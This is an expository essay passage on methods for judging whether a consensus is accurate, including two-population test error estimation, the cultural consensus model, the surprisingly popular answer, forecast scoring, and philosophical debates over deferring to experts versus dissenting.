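Researchers can also estimate accuracy with only two sources if they compare them in two populations. In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) studied two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. They used results from 555 people in a school district in the southern United States, where tuberculosis was rare, and 1,322 people in a study at a Missouri sanatorium, where it was common.

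The tests disagreed about 13 people in the school district and 68 in the sanatorium. Few people in the school district were ill, so most disagreements there had to be false alarms. In the sanatorium, most had to be cases that one test had missed. In each population, a person can be positive on both tests, only the Mantoux, only the Tine, or neither. The shares of people in these four groups add up to 1, so each population provides three independent numbers. Two populations provide six, which is enough to estimate each test's rates of false alarms and missed cases, and how common the disease was in each place.

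Hui and Walter estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4 per cent of cases and the Tine test 3.1 per cent. They could check these figures against 362 patients in whom doctors had confirmed tuberculosis by growing the bacteria in a laboratory. Among those patients, the Mantoux missed 3.0 per cent and the Tine 3.3 per cent, and both differences from the estimates are well within the margin of error.

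This is a good result given that the example did not suit the method especially well. Hui and Walter say that independent errors are a reasonable assumption when tests work in unrelated ways, as an X-ray and a blood test do. The Mantoux and the Tine both rely on a skin reaction on the arm, so both might have missed a patient whose skin didn't react. The laboratory check suggests that this did little harm to the estimates of missed cases, but the check did not cover false alarms. The method also assumes that each test has the same error rates in schools and sanatoriums. The data can't be used to check this, because estimating the six unknowns takes all six numbers.

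Doctors don't always have a laboratory test they can trust. *Diagnostic Test Accuracy in Childhood Pulmonary Tuberculosis* (2016) used a related method on 749 South African children in hospital with suspected tuberculosis. It treated growing the bacteria as only one of five imperfect tests, and estimated from the combined results that 27 per cent of the children had the disease.

Hui and Walter also note that researchers who treat the standard test as perfect count an error against the new test whenever the standard test is wrong and the new one is right. For this reason, computer diagnosis looked worse than it was when researchers judged it by a physician's opinion. People who judge past opinion by present opinion make the same mistake. If present opinion is 90 per cent accurate, past opinion is 80 per cent accurate, and their errors are independent, past opinion will appear only 74 per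 cent accurate.

### Students, and diseases in Guatemala

Anthropologists face a similar problem when they ask people in another society about plants, illnesses or relatives, get conflicting answers, and don't know who is well informed. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) proposed the *cultural consensus model* to solve it. The model assumes that each person either knows an answer or guesses. For yes-or-no questions, the share of answers a person knows, called competence, equals 2*p* − 1, so the model's equations are the same as those used above for the three societies.

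They first tried the model on questions whose answers they knew. They gave 40 true-or-false questions on general knowledge to 41 students at the University of California, Irvine, and estimated each student's competence from the agreement between students. These estimates correlated at 0.93 with the competence calculated from the right answers. They were slightly too high, averaging 0.54 instead of 0.49, as we would expect if the students shared some mistakes. When the researchers used the estimates to give better students more weight, the model got 39 of the 40 questions right. The one it got wrong was whether the star of the film *Spartacus* was named Burton. Most students thought so, but the star was Kirk Douglas.

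The model did nearly as well with four students, two good and two poor, and got 37 questions right. That is only one more than either good student got alone, but the researchers could not have identified the good students without the model or the answers. *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* warns that some people will agree with the group more than others by luck, so a difference in estimated competence may not reflect a real difference in knowledge.

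Romney and colleagues then applied the model to answers from 24 people in a Guatemalan town, who had sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious. The answers fitted the model well. One factor, competence, explained 69 per cent of the variation between people, and the next largest explained 8 per cent. The model classified every disease with more than 99.99 per cent confidence.

Townspeople had also said which diseases needed "hot" remedies and which needed "cold" ones. For these answers, the two leading factors explained 23 and 20 per cent, and 11 of the 23 people had negative scores on the first, which the model does not allow. Romney and colleagues concluded that the townspeople had no shared set of beliefs about this. So the model can sometimes show when there is no consensus.

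The model can't show that a consensus is true. In Guatemala, 17 of the 24 people said that polio was not contagious. From that split, the model would almost certainly have classed polio as not contagious, with very high confidence, although the virus spreads from person to person. All 24 also said that gastritis was not contagious. Most gastroenterologists would have said the same at the time, before doctors accepted that an infectious bacterium often causes gastritis.

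This is not a problem for an anthropologist who only wants to know what people in the town believe. *Cultural consensus theory*, a guide to the method, describes its results as the "culturally appropriate or correct" answers. Someone asking whether mainstream opinion is reliable needs to know which of the two they are. The students' test worked because what educated Californians believed about general knowledge was mostly true.

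### The surprisingly popular answer

In all these methods, a minority has little chance against a majority that shares a mistake. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) give the minority a better chance. They ask people to give their own answer and to predict how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

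The main example in "A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem" is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know Philadelphia is a large and historic city in the state. The capital is Harrisburg, and people who know this usually also know that many others don't. They therefore expect to be in the minority, while people who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them. As a result, "no" gets more votes than people predicted on average.

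Prelec and colleagues explain why this works by imagining two possible worlds. In one, Philadelphia is the capital and 90 per cent of people say yes. In the other, which is the actual world, it isn't the capital but 60 per cent still say yes. People know both figures and at first think the two worlds equally likely. Each person gets private evidence and answers accordingly. Someone whose evidence points to yes should now think it 60 per cent likely that Philadelphia is the capital, and should predict that 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78 per cent will say yes. Someone whose evidence points to no should think it 20 per cent likely and predict 66 per cent. The average prediction is about 73 per cent, but only 60 per cent actually say yes, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer.

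The exact figures don't matter. Every sensible prediction falls between the percentages for the two worlds, while the actual vote matches the percentage for the real one. So if the right answer is always more popular in the world where it is right than in the world where it is wrong, it will get more votes than predicted. The majority's answer can also exceed predictions. When Prelec and colleagues asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is, most people said yes, and the share who did was higher than predicted.

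Asking people how confident they are does not solve the problem as well. People who were wrong about Philadelphia were about as confident as people who were right. Prelec and colleagues also proved that two questions can produce the same votes and the same confidence but have opposite correct answers.

Across 490 test items, the method made 21 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote. The items included US state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions that dermatologists classed as benign or malignant, and modern artworks that art professionals and students priced. The reduction was 48 per cent for state capitals, but only 14 per cent for general knowledge.

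The art experiment shows how a majority can do worse than its members. People assume that few artworks are expensive, so they hesitate to put a high price on one they don't recognise. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 per cent chance of saying that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority said so only 10 per cent of the time. The new method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50 to about 25 per cent, which removed the bias.

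Prelec and colleagues also simulated answers to randomly generated questions. A majority of 90 per cent was right about 90 per cent of the time, while a majority of 55 per cent was hardly better than a coin toss. This supports treating a consensus as stronger evidence than a bare majority, though the figures depend on how the researchers generated the questions.

### Later tests

State capitals suit the method unusually well because a city's large size misleads nearly everyone who gets the answer wrong, and people who know the right answer can easily guess why others don't. *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy* (Zhang, Jahani and colleagues, 2025) re-examines two sets of answers from an earlier study, *Hidden Experts in the Crowd*. On 50 questions about state capitals, the majority was wrong 24 times and the surprisingly popular answer 7 times, which is 71 per cent fewer errors. On 500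 statements about school science, the majority was wrong 114 times and the surprisingly popular answer 81 times, which is 29 per cent fewer.

Zhang and colleagues propose a rule that is easier to explain. It picks the answer of whichever group, those who think a statement is true or those who think it is false, better predicts everyone's average estimate. It was wrong on only 2 of the state capitals and 79 of the science statements. People who understand a subject apparently also tend to understand what others think about it, although the link was weaker for harder questions.

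The method has done less well at predicting the future. Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018) tested it on a season of American football in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*. They first reported that it picked the winner in 174 of 256 games, using the answers of people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable. They later found a coding error and lowered the figure to 170 in *Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method”*. There they describe the result as slightly worse than a majority vote of the same people, although their game-by-game counts give the majority 168, so the method made almost no difference either way.

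In one of those games, people predicted on average that 20 per cent would pick the Cleveland Browns to beat the Pittsburgh Steelers, and 22 per cent did. The method therefore picked the Browns, although more than three-quarters of the participants had picked the Steelers, and the Steelers won. When nearly everyone agrees, a tiny misjudgement about the size of the minority can overturn the result. This is a serious weakness when the method is used on a consensus belief.

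Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, preregistered and ran three further tests. They identified experts partly by self-ratings and partly by a quiz on the subject. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| What people predicted | Who predicted | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
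| 216 football games | All students | 53.9 | 51.4 |
| 216 football games | Top scorers on the quiz | 59.0 | 60.2 |
| 110 US elections | Everyone | 79.1 | 80.0 |
| 110 US elections | Self-rated experts | 77.3 | 71.8 |
| 110 US elections | Top scorers on the quiz | 79.6 | 82.7 |
| 465 basketball games | Mostly well-informed fans | 65.9 | 67.3 |

The method did better whenever the participants knew the subject well, but by so little that chance could explain it. In the elections, its lead among the top scorers was three or four races. Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. They explain the pattern by saying that experts know more about what other people know.

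The method also works only if people have the relevant evidence. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that if the available evidence is misleading, the answer that fits it best may be wrong. In ancient Changsha, for example, where people recited charms over snake bites, there was no informed minority that knew about clinical trials.

Preference falsification causes a different problem. In the village where everyone secretly wanted to get rid of the headman, each person would have predicted very few critics, and an anonymous survey would have found a hundred. Criticism would have been surprisingly popular because people were hiding it, whether or not the headman deserved it. In a society that punishes heresy, the method may find the most widespread secret opinion rather than the best-informed one.

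### Predictions that come due

Later events can provide an independent check on beliefs that imply something about the future. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* describes a project in which people forecast the answers to 61 questions about disease. Researchers gave each forecast a Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened, so lower scores are better. The combined forecast scored 0.238, compared with 0.460 for chance, and did worse than chance on only six questions.

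On the 54 questions that allowed a fair comparison, the average individual scored 0.466, no better than chance (lower scores are better). A simple average of everyone's forecasts scored 0.331, and only six people beat it. A group can therefore be much more reliable than its typical member, and the researchers could show this without first deciding who the experts were.

Anyone could score a society's consensus in the same way by writing down what it implies about the next ten years and then checking what happened. The predictions have to be specific, because people can reinterpret vague ones to fit almost anything. A correct prediction supports only the part of the belief that produced it. For example, Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets fairly well, even though it wrongly put the Earth at the center of the universe.

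### Contradictions

A group's beliefs can also contradict one another, and then at least one of them is false. Followers of Aristotle believed that heavy objects fall faster than light ones in proportion to their weight. Galileo imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. By their reasoning, the light stone should slow the heavy one, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair also weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should fall faster. Galileo could therefore show that something was wrong with the belief without doing an experiment.

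Counting contradictions gives a minimum number of errors. If a society has 100 consensus beliefs, and we can find five sets of them that each contain a contradiction, with no belief in more than one set, at least five of the 100 are false. This is like the minimum for two societies that disagree, except that here all the errors are in one society's beliefs.

Majority opinions can contradict each other even if no individual is confused. Suppose a third of voters want lower taxes and less spending, a third want higher taxes and more spending, and a third think the country can have lower taxes and more spending. Two-thirds then want lower taxes and two-thirds want more spending, although only a third think the country can have both. But when the claims in a strong consensus contradict each other, some individuals are usually contradicting themselves. If 90 per cent of people accept each of three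 claims that can't all be true, at least 70 per cent accept all three.

Contradiction is much stronger evidence of error than consistency is of accuracy. A novel may contain no contradictions, and Soviet textbooks could have been consistent about a false theory of heredity.

### A record on other questions

When we can't check the answers to a question, we can look at how well the same people answered questions we can check. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) describes this as a common way to improve forecasts, although the necessary records often don't exist.

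Even on closely related questions, such a record may help only a little. In Rutchick and colleagues' election study, the people who did best on the political quiz predicted 67 per cent of the races correctly, compared with 61 per cent for all participants. For football, where the quiz covered the game's rules and history, the figures were 55 and 53 per cent.

A group's track record also tends to overstate its accuracy, because the questions outsiders can check are often ones on which the group has found and corrected its own mistakes. For example, anyone who judged the medicine of ancient Changsha by its maps would have been far too optimistic about the medicine. A track record is a better guide when the group used similar evidence and methods for the checked and unchecked questions, and when it gave the checked answers before it could see the results.

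### Moral questions

Most of these methods fail for moral questions, even if moral claims can be true. The agreement formula could take three societies' views on divorce, euthanasia and obedience and produce an accuracy estimate for each, but researchers would have to assume that at least one society is right more often than not, which moral sceptics doubt. Researchers would also have to assume that the societies make independent mistakes, although people everywhere may share a bias towards themselves, their relatives or their own species. If there are no moral truths, the formula would only measure how closely each society follows whatever the three have in common.

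Prelec and colleagues say their method can handle claims nobody can verify, such as those in disputes about law, history and artistic merit. It would also return an answer about the death penalty, but it is unclear what that answer would mean. The method relies on more people believing a claim in a world where it is true than in a world where it is false, and it is hard to say what people would believe in a world where slavery was right. Nobody can test the method on moral questions as it was tested on state capitals, because there is no agreed list of moral answers to mark it against. For the same reason, there is no record of accuracy on moral questions to draw on.

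Predictions can still test the factual claims behind a moral opinion, such as the claim that the death penalty deters murder. Looking for contradictions works almost as well for moral beliefs as for factual ones, because it doesn't require knowing the right answers. Many Americans in the 1840s believed both that all men were created equal and that slavery was just. Anyone who accepted that enslaved people were men had to give up one of these beliefs. Abolitionists rejected the belief that slavery was just. In 1848 John C. Calhoun, a slave-owning senator from South Carolina, told the Senate that believing in equality was the mistake.

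## When should a person depart from the mainstream view?

Calhoun and the abolitionists saw the same contradiction between slavery and equality, but they gave up different beliefs. Finding a fault in a mainstream view often isn't enough to work out what to believe instead. A person who finds one can become less sure of the view or adopt a rival, but adopting a rival requires much more evidence.

Few people can weigh that evidence themselves, because many expert questions involve more studies than anyone could read, and judging the studies takes training. An outsider can more easily ask why the experts agree.

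### What explains the agreement?

In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that we can infer a claim's truth from a consensus when shared knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement. We reason the same way when we hear squeaking in the kitchen, find chewed cheese and a hole under the cupboard, and conclude that there is a mouse, because a mouse best explains all of this.

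Agreement among experts can have other explanations. They may have been lucky, something may have misled them all, or they may have agreed in public for reasons unrelated to truth. In 1956, for example, leading geneticists wrote a report on radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences. They hid their wide disagreement about how much radiation was safe because they feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject and thought the public would cope badly with uncertainty.

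Miller gives three conditions that together make knowledge the best explanation:

- **Shared standards.** The experts must mean the same thing by their main terms and accept the same kinds of evidence. A UN conference on population in 1994 agreed on a document about "reproductive rights", but by one account it left such terms vague enough for each party to read them in its own way.
- **Converging evidence.** Several kinds of evidence must appear to support the claim, because a fault in one method is unlikely to give the same result in the others.
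- **Social diversity.** The experts must differ in their backgrounds and interests, so that no shared interest or bias explains their agreement.

To show why converging evidence isn't enough, Miller imagines that studies of disease rates and chemical studies of smoke all suggest passive smoking doesn't raise the risk of lung cancer. We then learn that tobacco companies paid for every study. The evidence still seems to converge, but the funding may explain the agreement better than knowledge does.

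Diversity doesn't guarantee that a consensus is correct either. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker argued that a large, varied and uncoerced group is unlikely to agree by accident. Miller's counterexample is the old consensus that bacteria don't cause stomach ulcers. Eddy Palmer's reputation, the theory that acid kills bacteria and the profits of drug companies were separate influences, but they all favoured this wrong answer.

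Philosophers also disagree about whether diversity matters in itself. Miller writes in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* that Jacob Stegenga thinks diversity is useful mainly because it brings in more evidence, and that too much of it can make a group less disciplined in judging that evidence. In the smoking example, more varied funding would matter a great deal, while a wider range of ages might add little. An outsider therefore has to ask which differences between experts are relevant to the question.

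### The Bendectin trials

In *Scientific Consensus and Expert Testimony in Courts*, Miller applies these conditions to Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. In the 1980s and early 1990s, many American families sued its maker, Merrell, claiming the drug had caused birth defects. Trial courts tended to side with the families at first, but from the mid-1980s they increasingly ruled for Merrell, partly because a scientific consensus had formed that the drug did not cause birth defects.

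Most of the studies of human births between 1981 and 1994 found no effect, and a few were inconclusive. But of nine animal experiments conducted between 1981 and 1988, four found harm, three found none and two were inconclusive. In 1985 a group of toxicologists wrote to the journal *Teratology* to say they doubted that anyone had shown the drug was safe. The courts helped to create the consensus they later deferred to. They increasingly refused to rely on animal experiments, which left researchers with less reason to do them, and the experiments nearly stopped.

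Miller concludes that this consensus did not rest on converging evidence. It wasn't socially diverse either, because it was really an agreement among epidemiologists, who study disease in human populations. He therefore thinks judges had no right to treat the agreement as a reason in itself. He does not say that Bendectin was harmful or that the courts decided wrongly, since the human studies may have been good enough on their own.

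Joseph Sanders, whose history of the trials Miller draws on, thinks the animal experiments broadly supported the human studies. Such experiments often use very large doses, at which almost any substance does harm, so they predict more birth defects than actually occur. If Sanders is right, we would expect a few alarming animal results even from a safe drug, and they should not have weakened the consensus much. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a morning sickness pill with the same active ingredients.

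Miller says that his conditions are a matter of degree, and applying them that way makes the Bendectin case easier to judge. Epidemiologists' agreement was weaker evidence than agreement that included toxicologists would have been, but it was still evidence. A juror who accepted all of Miller's criticisms should have relied less on the consensus and more on the studies themselves, but those criticisms did not support the claim that the drug had injured anyone.

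### How the experts reached agreement

Naomi Oreskes, the historian who studied the rejection of continental drift, pays more attention to how scientists reach a consensus. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Defending Science in a Post-fact Era*, she says trust in science should depend on consensus, diversity, method, evidence and values. In her book *Why Trust Science?* (2019), she applies much of this to scientific communities by asking whether their members have different backgrounds and commitments, whether they have used different methods, whether dissenters have had a real chance to make their case, and whether the community can criticise itself.

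Oreskes also examines cases in which scientists went wrong, including eugenics and the "limited energy theory", according to a review by the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. The American doctor Edward Clarke used that theory in 1873 to argue that higher education would harm women's reproductive health, because the body had only a limited amount of energy. Mary Putnam Jacobi, a doctor and one of his critics, collected evidence from women themselves. A profession with more women would probably have asked for such evidence sooner. Oreskes (2019) explains in *Why Should We Trust Science?* that scientific bodies now seek varied panels partly for this reason, a practice scholars call the "balancing of bias".

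Miller writes in *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2024) that he used to think accounts like Oreskes's were inadequate, because a community can follow good procedures and still end in error. He now thinks their approaches complement each other. Oreskes tells scientists how to reach a consensus that deserves trust, while his own conditions help outsiders judge one that already exists. In practice, people using either approach would look at many of the same facts.

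The book also discusses when an outsider needs to investigate at all. Nobody needs a theory of consensus to accept that insulin treats type 1 diabetes, because the effect is specific and plain. Outsiders need more caution when experts leave their own field, as in May 2020, when Israel's National Security Council asked a panel of mostly physicists how the country should end its coronavirus restrictions. Good science can also fail in a new setting. After radioactive fallout reached sheep pastures in Cumbria, in northern England, in 1986, scientists predicted that contamination would soon fall. They were wrong because their model came from alkaline clay soils, which trap radioactive caesium, while Cumbria's acid peat lets plants take it up again.

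An outsider can sometimes find a weakness in a consensus by looking abroad. Early in 2020, the experts advising the British government agreed that lockdowns would be ineffective and impractical in the UK. Two parliamentary committees later criticised ministers for not challenging this advice. Whatever the merits of lockdowns, ministers could see other countries taking a different approach, so their advisers' agreement should not have made them very confident.

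Miller also thinks a community need not wait for dissenters who demand a standard of proof that no study could meet in a reasonable time. Complete unanimity is suspicious, because in any large group we would expect a few people to be unconvinced even by good evidence. He adds that acting on a dissenting view should spread the risk of error fairly, and that the view should reach policymakers by a politically legitimate process. These two requirements may help a government decide what to act on, but they are a poor guide to belief, because a claim can be true even if a company lobbied for it.

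### Opinions people are afraid to voice

Preference falsification can make a consensus look stronger than it is, so an outsider also needs to know which opinions people are hiding. In 2004, the essayist Paul Graham suggested several ways to find them. He begins by asking whether you hold any opinion you would be reluctant to express in front of your peers. He thinks that if you don't, you probably believe whatever you are told.

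Graham supports this by comparing opinions to maps. Mapmakers deliberately include small mistakes, and a rival map with the same mistake is almost certainly a copy. Two surveyors working separately would record the same real streets but wouldn't invent the same false one. Similarly, people who share all of their society's opinions must also share its mistakes, and they are unlikely to have made all of those mistakes independently.

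Agreeing with one's society on every question is good evidence of copying. If a woman who thought for herself had a 95 per cent chance of agreeing with her society on each of 100 unrelated questions, she would agree on all 100 less than 1 per cent of the time. But nobody has a list of their own society's mistakes, so complete agreement can suggest that someone copied their opinions without showing which of them are wrong. People who disagree with their society may also have copied their opinions from a different group, such as an online forum that their colleagues despise.

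Graham also recommends looking at statements that get people into trouble. He points out that nobody is punished for saying that people in Pittsburgh are ten feet tall, because nobody will believe it. He suspects that the statements that make people angriest are those they fear might be true. But people also get angry about false statements that others might believe. For example, a doctor who told diabetics to stop taking insulin would rightly get into serious trouble.

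To illustrate this test, suppose that 50 of 1,000 unpopular claims are true, and that people get into trouble for 40 per cent of the true ones and 10 per cent of the false ones. They get into trouble for 20 true claims and 95 false ones. A claim that brings trouble therefore has a 17 per cent chance of being true, compared with 5 per cent for unpopular claims in general. It is worth a closer look but is still probably false. If false claims bring trouble as often as true ones, the test gives no information.

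According to Graham, attacking a claim with a label instead of calling it untrue is one sign that people are punishing the claim without refuting it. The German general Erich Ludendorff used "defeatist" in 1917 against people who wanted a negotiated peace, and Churchill's supporters used it against their opponents in 1940. Many people today would say that the "defeatists" were right in Germany in 1917 and wrong in Britain in 1940, so the label didn't show whether the people it was used against were right.

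Finally, Graham suggests comparing taboos across societies. If an idea is taboo here but was considered harmless in many other times and places, we may be mistaken. In the early 1990s, Harvard told its staff in a brochure that it was inappropriate to compliment a colleague's clothes, a rule he thinks few other cultures would recognise. The comparison works well for local oddities like this one, but it would also suggest that we may be mistaken in thinking slavery wrong, because people in many past societies could defend it without causing offence, while anyone who did so today would face outrage.

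Graham claims only that his tests find forbidden claims that might be true, and they can do that. Agreement is weaker evidence when people face punishment for disagreeing, so someone who discovers a taboo has a reason to trust the consensus less. But the taboo alone is little reason to believe the forbidden claim.

### The case for deference

Michael Huemer argued in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005) that people should often not make up their own minds about disputed questions that experts have studied. He compared three policies: adopting the view most experts hold, suspending judgement, and studying the arguments to reach one's own conclusion. Experts usually know more than other people and have spent far longer on the question, so a non-expert who reads some of the arguments and then overrules the experts will probably be wrong more often than one who defers to them.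 When the experts are divided, Huemer thought it safer to suspend judgement.

Suppose that experts are right about 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions in some field, that you would be right about 70 per cent, and that your errors are independent of theirs. They would be right and you wrong on 27 per cent of questions, and the reverse on 7 per cent, so they would be right in about 79 per cent of your disagreements. If you always followed your own judgement instead of theirs, your accuracy would fall from 90 to 70 per cent.

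The same figures show that thinking for yourself can still be useful. When you reach the experts' answer independently, it is right about 95 per cent of the time. If you disagree with them, your confidence in their answer should fall from 90 to 79 per cent, which is still far above half.

Deferring also takes judgement, because a person has to decide who the experts are. Identifying them is usually, but not always, easier than settling the question itself. In a 2009 survey, most specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards belief in God, while most philosophers overall did not. The specialists know the arguments better, but believers may be more likely to choose the subject.

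Gregory Lewis, a British doctor, argued in his 2017 essay *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* that people should adopt the view experts generally hold rather than the one they personally find convincing, even if they are well informed themselves. Your judgement isn't more accurate just because it is yours. In the same way, if your thermometer reads 25 degrees and ten equally good ones read 20, owning it gives you no reason to trust it over the others.

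If everyone deferred, nobody would contribute new evidence, and the group would be like the farmers who copied their neighbours and ignored their own trials. Lewis addresses this by separating how a question looks to you from what you believe after taking everyone else's judgement into account. Researchers can report and pursue their own impressions, which gives others something to learn from, while basing their beliefs on the combined view. A doctor in 1983 could have thought it worth testing whether bacteria caused ulcers while believing that they probably didn't.

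### When nobody gains from correcting a mistake

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer, attacked this kind of modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He thinks we should ask whether anyone who noticed an error in the accepted view could gain by correcting it. Investors can profit by buying shares that are obviously too cheap, and their buying raises the price. An amateur who thinks a share price is wrong is therefore probably mistaken. But someone who thinks houses are too expensive has no easy way to bet against them, so house prices can stay too high even if many people know it.

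Yudkowsky describes three ways institutions can leave errors in place. Decision-makers may gain nothing by getting decisions right. The people who know the answer may be unable to convince those who decide. Or several parts of a system may need to change at once, so nobody can improve it alone. For example, a young scientist may know that a journal publishes poor work but still need to publish there because employers judge applicants by whether they have.

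One of Yudkowsky's examples is the Bank of Japan, which he believed was keeping money too scarce and greatly reducing the country's growth. Its governors would not have become rich by changing the policy. Some economists had already made the same criticism, and he thinks choosing the better side in an existing expert dispute is much easier than discovering something every expert has missed. The bank loosened its policy in 2013, and he took the growth that followed as support for the critics, although an economy can grow for many other reasons.

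In another example, his wife had winter depression that the usual light box had not cured. He wondered whether far more light would help, found no study of it, and put up more than a hundred bulbs at home. She improved. With one patient and no comparison, this is weak evidence that the bulbs worked, but it is better evidence that a cheap and fairly obvious idea can go untested when nobody has much reason to test it.

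Bad incentives could allow a mistaken consensus to survive, but a true consensus can exist under the same incentives. People can also easily invent a story about bad incentives for almost any profession they disagree with. Dissenters have incentives too, since a book that attacks the experts may sell better than one that agrees with them. Yudkowsky recommends running experiments, placing bets and admitting mistakes quickly. This is good advice because it gives dissenters an independent check on their judgement, but it is hard to follow on questions that no experiment can settle.

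### Doubting and dissenting

Suppose that experts reach a consensus on 1,000 questions and are wrong about 100 of them, or 10 per cent. Each consensus view has ten rival views, all incompatible with one another, so there are 10,000 dissenting views. At most one rival can be right on each of the 100 questions the experts got wrong, and none can be right on the other 900. So at most 100 of the 10,000 dissenting views, or 1 per cent, are true. The share is lower if nobody has yet thought of some of the right answers.

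Now suppose we discover a serious weakness in one consensus, such as a taboo or a shared source of money, and the chance that it is wrong rises from 10 to 50 per cent. The ten rivals share the other 50 per cent, so each has on average a 5 per cent chance of being right, and the consensus is still ten times as likely as a typical rival. The consensus would have to be more than about 91 per cent likely to be wrong before the average rival became more likely to be right.

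Some rivals to a consensus are much better than average, and we need evidence to tell which. If a rival starts with a 1 per cent chance of being true and the consensus with 90 per cent, the rival can overtake it only with evidence that is more than 90 times as likely if the rival is true as if the consensus is. Such evidence sometimes appears. The 1992 Houston trial, for example, found that treating the bacterial infection stopped most duodenal ulcers from coming back, which the bacterial theory predicted and the acid theory did not. General complaints about closed-minded gastroenterologists would have supported the false rivals to the acid theory as much as the bacterial theory.

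On a yes-or-no question, any confidence we lose in the consensus answer goes to the opposite answer. But if the consensus is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the opposite answer has only a 10 per cent chance of being right. Dissenters also usually claim more than that the consensus is wrong, and this requires more evidence. For example, someone who says that acid is not the main cause of ulcers needs less evidence than someone who names the bacterium responsible.

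People sometimes have good reason to act on a view they think is probably false. If extra lamps had a one-in-twenty chance of relieving a severe depression, they could still be worth trying, because they are cheap and easy to remove. But giving up a proven treatment on the same odds would usually be a terrible decision.
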